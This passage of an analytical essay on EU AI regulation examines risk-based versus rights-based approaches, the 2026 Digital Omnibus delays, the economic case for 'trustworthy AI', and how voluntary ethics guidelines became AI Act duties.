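Digital rights groups such as Access Now objected to this whole approach. In 2020, Access Now told the Commission that anyone who wanted to use AI, in any sector, should first have to show through an impact assessment that it would not violate human rights. In a 2021 essay, "The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks", it argued that people have rights at every level of risk, and that a violation does not become acceptable because the system behind it belongs to a class that looks harmless.

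The Commission's own example of a hospital appointment system illustrates this concern. Suppose the system predicts which patients will miss their appointments and books a second patient into the same slot. If disabled patients miss more appointments because they have trouble with transport, they will more often have to wait when they do arrive. Nobody is injured, and the fault would probably not count as a significant risk. Yet the hospital may have discriminated against its disabled patients, which can be just as unlawful as discriminating against them in surgery. Under the White Paper, the supplier would have had no specific duty to look for the problem or keep records that might reveal it.

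The Commission answered that an application that is not high-risk "remains entirely subject to already existing EU-rules", so the patients would keep any claim they had under discrimination and data protection law. Critics sometimes write as if no law applied to the low-risk class. But the Commission also conceded in the White Paper that the opacity of AI makes it hard to identify and prove breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Special duties to test systems and keep records partly remedy that problem. Without them, the hospital's patients would have the same trouble getting evidence as the rejected job applicant.

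In 2014, when legislators were negotiating the GDPR, Europe's data protection authorities accepted that a company's duties to document and assess its work could vary with risk, but insisted that people's rights should not. That distinction seems right, but it leaves open how far the duties can be reduced before the rights become hard to use. The AI Act imposes almost no such duties for most systems.

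### Costs in the balance

The groups also complained that a risk-based law lets companies' costs count against people's rights. Suppose a law would make 500 suppliers of recruitment software spend €20,000 each on testing for bias, or €10 million in total. If one product in 50 discriminates, and each of those ten products ranks 2,000 people, the law protects 20,000 applicants at a cost of €500 each. Legislators who apply Article 5(4) have good reason to make this calculation. An applicant who was refused a job because of her sex might reply that her right not to suffer discrimination should not be weighed against money.

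Both are right, because they are discussing different things. The cost of testing may affect how much precaution the law demands, but it cannot make the discrimination lawful. In practice, though, less precaution will mean more discrimination. Legislators who save the suppliers €10 million should therefore say how many more applicants they expect to be discriminated against as a result. They can easily avoid saying so if they just call the saving "proportionate".

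Regulators also have limited means. An authority with 20 inspectors, each able to examine ten systems a year, could check 200 systems a year. If it had to supervise 20,000, it would reach each one about once a century. If it concentrated on the 2,000 most dangerous, it would reach each one every ten years, which is still infrequent but might deter suppliers from breaking the rules. Universal duties that nobody enforces would do little for the hospital's patients. Limited means are therefore a good reason to inspect some systems more often than others, but not to exempt the rest from all duties, because records can help a claimant in court even if no inspector has seen them.

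Industry and many governments wanted the high-risk class to be as small as possible. In October 2020, 14 member states, led by Denmark and including France and Spain, argued in a joint paper that classifying AI as high-risk should be the exception, and recommended voluntary labels and self-regulation. After the Commission proposed the Act, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study behind that estimate replied that the figure was far too high, partly because many companies already followed some of the required procedures. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause.

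### The Digital Omnibus: new dates

The companies got much of the pause they wanted. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package of changes to EU digital law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm summary, quotes the stated aim as "timely, smooth, and proportionate implementation". Séjourné was by then an executive vice-president of the Commission, responsible for industrial strategy rather than digital policy.

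Parliament and the Council finished adopting the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply.

| Rules | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
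| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay covers almost everything the Act requires of high-risk systems, including the duty of public bodies to assess effects on fundamental rights. The city could therefore start using its housing benefit tool in early 2027 without that assessment, although the GDPR and the Charter would still apply.

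High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin in December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, as in the original Act, but has no end date for systems meant for private companies. A supplier that sells one copy of its recruitment software to a private company in November 2027 can go on selling the same model to such companies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided that it does not change the design significantly.

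Soares (2026) warned in April, in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that the delay could leave some of the most sensitive systems permanently outside the rules. The danger is real but probably smaller than "permanently" suggests, because most suppliers need to improve their software to keep customers. But the exemption gives them a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make the software fairer.

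### What the Omnibus cut and what it added

Several duties also became lighter:

- Staff training: companies must now "support the development" of their staff's understanding of AI. Previously they had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Safety components: AI in a product no longer counts as high-risk if it only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
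- Machinery: AI in machines moves out of most of the Act and into machinery law, to which the Commission must add corresponding requirements by August 2028.
- Overlapping laws: the Commission may limit certain duties where product legislation already gives equal protection.
- Mid-sized companies: firms somewhat too large to count as small or medium-sized may use simpler documentation and face lower maximum fines.

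A company with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million could previously have faced a fine of up to €15 million for breaching the high-risk duties. Its maximum fine is now 3 per cent of turnover, or €3 million. The higher limits for prohibited practices still apply to it.

The most revealing dispute was over the Act's requirement that companies register a system in a public database when they use Article 6(3) to declare it not high-risk. According to Cooley, the Commission wanted to abolish this requirement, but Parliament and the Council refused. They did remove the company's summary of its reasons and the list of countries where the system is available from the database entry. Researchers can still see which exemption the company relied on, but only national authorities can ask for the full assessment.

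In other respects the Omnibus made the law stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that can readily produce either and lack reasonable safeguards. These bans do not help benefit claimants or job applicants. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, more powers over systems built on general-purpose models.

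### How the legislators argued for it

The original AI Act cites Article 5 TEU and states that the Act does not go beyond what is necessary. None of the 47 recitals of the Omnibus cites that article. The omission has no legal effect, since the treaty applies anyway, but the recitals use proportionality more loosely than the treaty does. The European Parliament and Council wrote that mid-sized companies struggle with paperwork as small ones do, and that this creates "a need for proportionality" in applying the Act. They called the shorter database entry "more proportionate" and said it struck a better balance.

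The legislators' main argument was that technical standards were missing. Companies that follow an official European standard can presume that they comply with the corresponding part of the Act, and without one they have to work out for themselves what terms like adequate accuracy mean. National authorities were also late. The legislators concluded that these delays would raise companies' costs "in a way that does not justify maintaining" the original date.

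This argument is reasonable up to a point, since a company that has to guess what the law requires may spend a great deal and protect nobody. But Caroli pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, so the Act could legally apply without the standards. She thought the lack of national enforcement bodies was the more substantial problem. If she is right, member states helped cause the delay and then voted through the Council to excuse it.

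The recitals also include no estimate of the harm to people from 16 more months without the duties, though they mention the extra cost to companies of keeping the original date. The legislators wrote that they were not reducing the level of protection the Act seeks to achieve. That may be true of the level in 2028, but a person rejected for a job by an untested system in 2027 has less protection than she would have had under the original Act.

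In the recitals, the legislators worked through the Charter's test only once, for the new bans on sexual images. They explained that the bans limit freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, respect the essence of both, and are proportionate. They did not similarly assess what the delay would do to the people affected by high-risk systems.

### Objections from both sides

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by nine organisations including EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty International, calls the law a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". The groups complained of weak evidence, a rushed timetable and the lack of a proper impact assessment. They could have cited Parliament's 2020 resolution, which called for such an assessment before any new rules, partly for the sake of small companies. If proportionality requires careful study before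 legislators impose a duty, it should arguably require the same before they postpone it.

They also objected to the change for machinery, because machinery law deals mainly with physical safety, while AI in a factory can also set the pace of work and monitor employees. This worry is only partly justified, because systems that monitor workers or allocate tasks according to their behaviour remain high-risk under Annex III, whether or not they are connected to a machine. The groups' fear about precedent is stronger. If companies can get a law reopened before it applies, they have less reason to prepare for the next one, and those that prepared on time have spent money that their competitors did not have to spend.

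Others thought the Omnibus did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only bought itself time. Banks welcomed the delay, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, though from August they still had to tell customers about their chatbots.

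Both Raposo and the campaigners have reason to distrust a delay, though they disagree about almost everything else. Waiting until December 2027 will not fix excessive duties, and if the duties are necessary, people need them now. A delay makes sense only if the EU uses the time to finish the standards and set up the authorities. Civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By then, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's research service found that by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Unless they finish well before December 2027, companies will be able to make the same case for another postponement.

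## The claim that European values build trust and competitive advantage

Companies that opposed strict AI rules described them as a cost. Between 2018 and 2020 the EU institutions more often described them as an investment, which would pay off because people would trust European AI and use more of it. If the institutions were right, legislators would seldom have to choose between protecting rights and promoting industry.

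The argument has four steps:

1. Rules that embody European values make AI trustworthy. In the White Paper, the European Commission explained trustworthy AI as "AI based on European values and rules".
2. People trust AI that is trustworthy. In its 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wrote that an ethical approach "will generate user trust".
3. Trust raises uptake. The Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", alongside a lack of investment and skills.
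4. Uptake and early standards help European firms. In paragraph 5 of its 2020 resolution, the European Parliament expected a values-based framework to give the EU "a unique competitive advantage".

The expert group called the result "responsible competitiveness". The Commission also promised to "export its values across the world", and if other countries adopted similar rules, European firms would already know how to follow them. But the expert group wrote in its draft that Europe can broadcast its ethical approach only "when competitive at global level". On that view, Europe needs some competitive success before its ethical approach can bring more, and it may never get that benefit if it starts out behind.

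The Commission's second economic argument was that a single EU law would spare companies from having to follow differing national rules. Denmark had already launched a prototype data ethics seal, and Malta a voluntary certificate. Companies might welcome a single law even if their customers trusted AI no more than before.

### When a certificate helps a market

Rules might increase sales by helping buyers identify good products. In 1970 George Akerlof showed that a market can fail if buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Suppose software that reads X-rays reliably is worth €100,000 to a hospital, unreliable software is worth €20,000, and half the products are of each kind. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, €60,000. If reliable software costs €70,000 to make, its suppliers will leave the market, and only unreliable software will remain. A certificate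 would bring the reliable suppliers back if hospitals had good reason to believe it.

This works because the hospital itself suffers if the software is bad. But an employer who buys recruitment software may not notice that it ranks women too low. The women have no say in the purchase, so their distrust does not reduce sales. People on housing benefit also can't take their claims to a city that doesn't use a fraud ranking. The trust argument is therefore strongest for products people choose for themselves and weakest for the systems that most threaten people's rights.

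### Whether software can be trustworthy

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the expert group, rejected the idea of trustworthy AI as soon as the guidelines appeared. In the abridged version of his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls it "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy. If a company or government is untrustworthy, he argues, good, robust AI just makes its unethical behaviour more effective. He thought the phrase was really about developing future markets, and this suspicion was behind his charge of ethics washing. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

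Many philosophers similarly distinguish trust from reliance. A doctor who sold my records would betray me, but a lift I rely on would not betray me by breaking down.

The expert group's draft guidelines explained that trust in AI includes trust in the way people build and use the technology, in the laws that govern it, and in the businesses and public bodies behind it. The final guidelines extended trustworthiness to all the people and processes around a system throughout its life. On this reading, "trustworthy AI" is shorthand, and Metzinger's point about machines does little to undermine the term, because a claimant is being asked to trust the city.

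But the answer makes the first step of the economic argument harder to defend, because rules about how software is designed cannot by themselves guarantee that the city will use it honestly.

### Acceptable risk as a substitute for trustworthiness

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object that the Commission's 2021 proposal treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. The proposal prohibits uses with "unacceptable" risks and requires a high-risk system's remaining risks to be acceptable, which in most cases the developer decides. Article 9 of the final Act keeps this requirement.

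A risk can be acceptable even when no one has good reason to trust the people who manage it. The fraud ranking might pass its assessment with a tolerable error rate. If the city then dismisses half the staff who hear appeals, an honest family could wait months for someone to correct a mistake. Laux and colleagues say institutions have to maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability. Their objection to a one-off label is a little too strong, since the Act also requires suppliers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. But that monitoring would not necessarily reveal a backlog of appeals.

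*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that judgements about risks to human rights are not merely technical and will promote trustworthiness only if the people who make them have legitimacy. Setting the acceptable error rate of the fraud ranking is one such judgement, and elected councillors ought to make it.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more sympathetic reading. Most people cannot examine an AI system, so they need a substitute for their own judgement, such as the CE marking already used on toys and kettles. Regulators oversee the certification. This division of labour is sensible, and people rely on it every day. Its weakness is that suppliers assess most of the high-risk uses in Annex III themselves, so the marking often means little more than that the supplier believes its product complies.

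### What makes people trust AI

The second step, that trustworthy AI will be trusted, is a claim about psychology. Laux and colleagues reviewed the research on trust in AI in public services and found that none of the empirical studies in their final sample had participants from the EU, which leaves a gap in the evidence for a European strategy.

Results from elsewhere are mixed. In one experiment, US residents trusted algorithmic judges less than human judges and were less willing to take a case to an algorithmic judge. In another study, respondents gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to an expert's, and making the algorithm more transparent had little effect. In Japan, a larger share of people preferred an AI-assisted nursing care plan when told that a human would remain involved.

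That last result gives some support to the EU's emphasis on human oversight, but it also shows that oversight can increase trust without protecting people. Laux and colleagues point out that the promise of a human overseer may reassure people even if the overseer has almost no influence on the decision. A company that only wanted trust could therefore save money by hiring someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

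Surveys also provide little evidence that people must trust AI before they use it. Between November 2024 and January 2025, researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, use had risen while trust had fallen.

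Europeans have similarly mixed feelings. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, a page on the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, presents Eurobarometer survey figures showing that more than 70 per cent of respondents think AI and robots make workplaces more productive, while two-thirds think they steal people's jobs. Neither answer quite measures trust, because someone can expect AI to work perfectly and fear for her job for that very reason.

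### Business use and the barriers to it

The EU's statistical office, Eurostat, measures AI use in companies with at least ten employees. According to data.europa.eu, the share of these companies using AI rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 8.1 per cent in 2023 and 20.0 per cent in 2025. In the 2025 survey of individuals, 32.7 per cent of all respondents and 64 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in the previous three months.

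Newer figures are higher. *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*, a table from the German statistical office Destatis, shows that 37 per cent of companies in Germany used AI in 2026. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, published by The Brussels Times in October 2026, reports a Eurobarometer survey that put the share at 42 per cent among small and mid-sized EU firms. That survey also counted "algorithmic management", software that helps managers organise work and may not involve AI, so its figure is not comparable with Eurostat's.

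The timing does not suggest that the AI Act caused the growth. Business use of AI barely changed between 2021 and 2023, while the Act was being negotiated, then more than doubled by 2025 as generative AI spread. The Act's duties for high-risk systems did not apply in any of those years. Part of the latest rise comes from a change in the survey, which covered eight AI technologies in 2025 instead of seven.

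EU rules also cannot explain the differences between countries, since they are the same in every member state. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) puts Denmark first in 2025, with 42 per cent of companies using AI, and Romania last, with 5.2 per cent. Danes also tend to trust their institutions more than Romanians do, so trust and AI use might well be positively correlated across countries. But Denmark is richer and has more people with digital skills. The correlation would not show whether trust led companies to adopt AI, using AI built trust, or money and skills encouraged both. A better test would take a group of similar companies, offer certified software to a random half and the same software without a certificate to the rest, and compare how much each half adopted.

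Eurostat also asks companies that have considered AI but do not use it to give their reasons. The figures come from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI).

| Reason for not using AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 52.5% | 53.6% |
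| Worries about breaching data protection and privacy | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| AI not useful to the company | 20.7% | 17.8% |

These companies made up only 11.1 per cent of those in the survey's scope in 2025. Roughly 69 per cent had neither used AI nor considered using it, and the answers to this question do not show why.

Few companies name ethics as an obstacle to using AI. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that in 2025, 3.45 per cent of all companies with 50 to 249 employees cited ethical considerations and 10.51 per cent cited a lack of expertise. The figures for larger companies are almost the same. This is only weak evidence against the Commission's view that distrust is one of the main obstacles, because the survey did not ask companies whether their customers distrusted AI.

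Legal uncertainty is a much more common reason, which supports the Commission's second argument, that companies want clear rules. But the share of companies citing it was one percentage point higher in 2025, after the AI Act had become law, than in 2024. Such a small change cannot show whether critics are right to blame the Act or supporters are right to blame the missing standards and guidance, particularly as the survey did not record which law companies found unclear.

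### From use to advantage

More use of AI may well make European companies more productive. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a study for the association of European chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) found that higher AI adoption was associated with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and automated processes. Her method controls for lasting differences, such as one country having long been richer than another, but it cannot control for everything that changes along with AI use, such as a company replacing old machinery in the same year it buys new software.

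Even if AI caused the whole gain, a furniture factory in Poland would benefit as much from American software as from European software, and so would its competitor in Ohio. Adopting AI makes European companies more competitive only if they do it faster or use it better than their rivals.

To gain a competitive advantage, European AI suppliers need customers who prefer AI made under European rules. But the AI Act applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, so a Californian supplier that meets the requirements can use the same CE marking. This equal treatment is fair and protects people better than a law for European firms alone would, but it also makes the "unique" advantage in Parliament's resolution hard to identify. European suppliers may have a head start in learning the rules, but large American companies can afford lawyers to help them comply.

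*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals who worked with AI in Ireland and the UK, whose views were also less optimistic than the resolution's. Six reported a conflict between fairness and profitability, while two observed that transparency could increase trust in decisions. The researchers found the participants through their own contacts, so the results can't be generalised to all companies. But they do suggest that the people who have to pay for fairness don't always see it as a selling point.

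### How far other countries followed

The Commission was more successful at spreading its principles abroad than at turning them into sales. It was closely involved in drafting the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in May 2019, and the G20 group of large economies endorsed them a month later. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) traces the later texts. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics has the support of 193 countries, but like the OECD and G20 texts, it is not legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but no signatory had ratified it as of March 2026.

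Binding EU law can also spread through what scholars call the Brussels effect. Foreign companies follow EU rules to sell in the EU, and may then find it simpler to follow them everywhere. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the AI Act, like the GDPR, applies to companies outside the EU if their systems affect people inside it.

Some countries have passed laws that resemble the Act. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026 and puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, but it bans no uses, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024. Japan passed a law without penalties in 2025, and the United States government has openly criticised the European approach. The Act has influenced the debate abroad, but other countries have been more willing to adopt its categories than its penalties.

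Even if more countries copied EU rules, European industry would not necessarily benefit. Many countries modelled their data protection laws on the EU's, yet Europe did not produce the dominant social networks or search engines. Nearly two years after the GDPR took effect, the Commission admitted in the White Paper that Europe had "a relatively weak position in consumer platforms".

### The Draghi report and the turn to simplification

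In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that von der Leyen had requested. He found that US companies had developed about 70 per cent of foundational AI models since 2017, and that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. He criticised the EU for having around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He counted the AI Act among the laws that burden companies in advance to prevent possible harm.

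Draghi argued that Europe needs growth to pay for its values, including its welfare states, not that it should give those values up. His argument reverses the order in Parliament's resolution, where values come first and produce prosperity.

Draghi's report is better evidence that Europe is behind than that regulation is the cause. The AI Act had entered into force only the month before, and he also blamed scarce investment and a fragmented market. Europe was already behind on investment in 2016, when, according to the White Paper, about €3.2 billion was invested in AI there and €12.1 billion in North America. *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, an opinion piece in The Next Web, similarly accepts that the Act has slowed business use somewhat but argues that capital and skills matter more. The Eurostat figures on expertise fit that view.

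The Commission nevertheless made simplification a priority. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability, saying that legislators were unlikely to agree on the text. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI obtain evidence and prove their case. That September, Draghi called for a pause in the rules for high-risk AI, and the Digital Omnibus postponed them the following year. By then, EU leaders seldom spoke of strict rules as the source of Europe's advantage.

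### Rights that have to pay for themselves

In the expert group's guidelines, people have rights because they are human. In the White Paper, the Commission called building an ecosystem of trust "a policy objective in itself". The expert group and the Commission also made an economic argument for protecting rights, aimed at companies and governments that might not have been persuaded without it.

Giving an additional reason for a policy can change how people judge it. If legislators defend bias tests by saying they will increase sales, opponents can fairly ask for the sales figures. If those are disappointing, the tests will look like a failed investment, even if they protected applicants as intended. Legislators can take costs into account, as Article 5(4) requires, without promising that every safeguard will make money.

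The economic argument also protects some people much better than others. Suppose recruitment software disadvantages Roma applicants, who make up one per cent of all applicants. Fixing it would cost the supplier €50,000 and might not bring in any new customers. On commercial grounds the supplier should leave it alone, but under discrimination law the group's small size is no excuse. The commercial incentive is also weak when harm is hidden, because applicants who never learn that software ranked them unfairly have no reason to lose trust in it.

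The Charter will still apply if the promised advantage never comes, because the EU cannot change it by ordinary legislation. But legislators can delay or repeal the duties to test systems and keep logs, and those duties could help a rejected applicant prove discrimination.

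## How the guidelines became binding duties

The duties to test systems and keep logs began as questions on the expert group's voluntary checklist, which firms in 2019 could answer however they liked or ignore. From December 2027, a company that sells recruitment software in the EU without examining its training data for bias will risk a fine of up to €15 million, or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if that is more. Some of the group's seven requirements are still only advice, and Parliament's plan for an official certificate of ethical compliance was not adopted.

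### The pilot and the revised checklist

The organisations that tested the checklist in the second half of 2019 could complete a survey or share their experience on an online forum, and some gave longer interviews. They had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in ethics than their competitors. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of what a reluctant company would do with the list.

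The trial was more useful for finding gaps in existing law on transparency, human oversight and traceability (the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output). Lawyers could have found the same gaps by reading the statutes, but companies could less easily dismiss the findings as a regulator's invention because many of them had taken part in the trial.

The European Commission expected the expert group to finish its revision by June 2020. The group published the new checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, on 17 July. An online version released with it gave users recommendations based on their answers. The group left the guidelines themselves unchanged.

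The new list starts with fundamental rights. Before turning to the seven requirements, an organisation should consider whether its system might discriminate, harm children, or limit privacy or freedom of expression. The list also covers practical aspects of human oversight, such as whether the people responsible for it have been trained and can stop the system safely. But the organisation assesses its own answers and need not show them to anyone. In the White Paper, the Commission had suggested turning the list into a "curriculum" for developers. By July it had consulted the public on binding duties.

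### The White Paper's requirements for high-risk AI

The Commission proposed six kinds of requirement for high-risk AI, one of them specific to remote biometric identification. The other five were:

- Training data: the data should cover enough situations to keep the system safe, and represent groups such as women and ethnic minorities well enough to avoid unlawful discrimination.
- Records: developers should document their data, programming and training methods, and in some cases keep the data themselves.
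- Information: users should know what the system is for, how accurate it is and in what conditions it works. People should also know when they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.
- Robustness and accuracy: results should be reproducible, and the system should cope with errors and attacks.
- Human oversight: people should supervise the system in a way that suits its use.

The guidelines had addressed everyone involved with AI, but the Commission now wanted to assign each duty to whoever could best deal with the risk. That would often be the developer before release and the organisation using the system afterwards. An inspector who found unrepresentative training data would then know which company was responsible.

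The White Paper also gave record-keeping a new purpose. Under the guidelines, a firm documents its system partly to find the cause of its own mistakes. The Commission wanted records that authorities could use to trace a questionable decision and check whether it was lawful. It added that the prospect of inspection might make developers think about the rules earlier, which would give them an outside incentive to practise ethics by design.

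The Commission thought that high-risk systems would need an "objective, prior conformity assessment", meaning testing, inspection or certification before sale. The assessment could include checks of the algorithms and the training data, and a supplier whose system failed might have to retrain it in the EU. Suppliers of other systems could apply for a voluntary quality label, whose requirements would bind them once they used it.

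Societal and environmental well-being did not become a requirement. The Commission wrote only that the Coordinated Plan, its joint programme with the member states, could address it.

### Parliament's draft regulation

Parliament explained why it wanted to go further in two recitals of its October 2020 resolution. According to recital Y, "common ethical principles are only efficient where they are also enshrined in law" and where someone is responsible for checking compliance. "Efficient" is probably a slip for "effective", the meaning given in the Polish text of the adopted resolution (the European Parliament's *Ramy aspektów etycznych sztucznej inteligencji, robotyki i powiązanych z nimi technologii* (2020)). In recital Z, Parliament said that guidance such as the expert group's is a good starting point but cannot ensure fair behaviour or guarantee people effective protection.

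Parltrack lists 1,489 amendments to the file. The plenary kept recitals Y and Z under the letters the Legal Affairs Committee had given them, but it voted separately on parts of Article 10 and of the definition of "injury or harm". The committee's report is therefore a less certain guide to what Parliament adopted on those two points.

Article 5 of the committee's draft applied to all AI, whatever its risk. Anyone developing or using AI in the EU would have had to fully respect human dignity, autonomy, safety and the other rights in the Charter. Under Article 51, the Charter does not generally bind private companies. The draft would have largely closed this gap, since EU legislation would have required even the maker of a simple chatbot to respect its users' Charter rights. However, the draft attached no compulsory assessment to Article 5, so somebody would usually have had to go to court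 to enforce it.

Most of the detailed duties, from Article 6 onwards, applied only to high-risk systems. Article 8 required these systems to be secure, reliable, accurate and "easily explainable", with a fallback plan and documentation that an authority could audit. The developer, deployer or user had to be able to show that the system met these safety requirements, so an inspector would not have had to prove a fault first.

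Other articles turned political hopes into duties. Under Article 10, any high-risk system had to respect workers' rights, avoid spreading disinformation and promote "quality education and digital literacy". It is hard to see how software that reads X-rays could promote digital literacy, or how an inspector could check whether it had done so. Article 11 was more workable. It required authorities to assess each high-risk system's use of energy and natural resources, its waste and its carbon footprint, and to ensure measures were in place to reduce the damage.

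The European Parliament committee's draft would have required every member state to designate an independent supervisory authority to decide whether a system was high-risk, assess its compliance and monitor it afterwards. Systems that passed would have received a European certificate of ethical compliance. Suppliers of other systems could have applied for the certificate voluntarily, and Parliament suggested requiring it for high-risk AI in public contracts. Under that requirement, the city could have bought its housing benefit tool only if the tool had been certified.

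Article 13 gave people a right to seek redress for harm caused by a high-risk system in breach of the rules. The committee defined harm broadly, including financial loss and the loss of a job opportunity. Parliament adopted a separate resolution on civil liability for AI the same day, according to *EP's Resolutions on Ethical Framework, Civil Liability and Intellectual Property Rights* (2020).

The draft began by explaining why principles need law, but it was surprisingly weak on penalties. The articles on duties and supervision set no fines and only told member states to take "all measures necessary". Some cross-references were also wrong. For example, Article 15 cites Article 17 for the supervisory authorities, which are in Article 18. The Commission's lawyers could easily have corrected these errors, but they would have had to write the penalties themselves.

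### What became of each requirement

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 followed the White Paper and existing product safety law more closely than it followed Parliament's draft. The final Act does acknowledge Parliament's request in a footnote, which an online annotated edition reproduces under *Recital (5)*.

| Requirement in 2019 | White Paper, 2020 | Parliament's draft, 2020 | AI Act, 2024 |
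|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Oversight in a form that suits the use | Article 7: "full human oversight at any time" | Articles 14 and 26: a design people can oversee, and competent people to do it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, reproducible results, resistance to attack | Article 8: security, reliability, a fallback plan | Articles 9 and 15: risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity |
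| Privacy and data governance | Suitable training data, existing privacy law | Articles 5, 12 and 17: existing privacy law, checks on outside data | Article 10: relevant and representative data; existing privacy law |
| Transparency | Records, information, notice that people face a machine | Article 8: documentation, explainability, notice to users | Articles 11 to 13, 50 and 86: documentation, logs, instructions, notices, explanations |
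| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Data that represent legally protected groups | Article 9: no bias or discrimination | Articles 10 and 16: checks for bias, accessibility; diverse teams voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No duty | Articles 10 and 11: social duties, environmental assessment | Article 95: mainly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Assessment before sale, inspection, access to courts | Articles 13 to 18: official assessment, certificate, redress | Articles 27, 43, 85 and 99: mostly self-assessment; complaints, fines |

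In its explanatory memorandum to the 2021 proposal, the Commission traced the minimum requirements to the guidelines, which it said more than 350 organisations had piloted. This makes the pilot sound more thorough than it was, because the organisations tested a questionnaire, not the legal duties later developed from it. In its impact assessment, the Commission estimated that those duties would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus the cost of verification.

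The requirements that became most binding were those an engineer can document and an inspector can examine. Under Article 10, the supplier of recruitment software must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The supplier must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any it finds. The guidelines had only recommended removing such bias "where possible".

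The law is also clearer now for the firm that needed applicants' ethnic origin to test for bias. The original Act allowed suppliers of high-risk systems to use such sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus has extended the legal basis for using such data. Legislators have partly settled a trade-off between privacy and non-discrimination that the guidelines had left to each firm.

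Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. Suppliers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short if the city stops someone's benefit in January and the appeal comes up in October. The article also does not clearly require a log of the reasons for each ranking, so a city that wants one should put it in the contract.

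Article 15 makes accuracy and resistance to attack legal duties, and the supplier must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. The Act does not set a minimum level. Software that is wrong one time in ten might be acceptable for sorting job applications that a person will read anyway, but unacceptable for reading X-rays.

The guideline on well-being became largely voluntary. Article 95 encourages codes of conduct on matters such as energy use and the diversity of development teams, but companies decide whether to sign them. One modest environmental exception is that developers of general-purpose models must document the models' known or estimated energy consumption. No general duty to consider society or future generations survived. A vague duty would have been hard to enforce fairly, as Parliament's Article 10 shows, but that excuse does not apply to energy use, which companies can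 measure.

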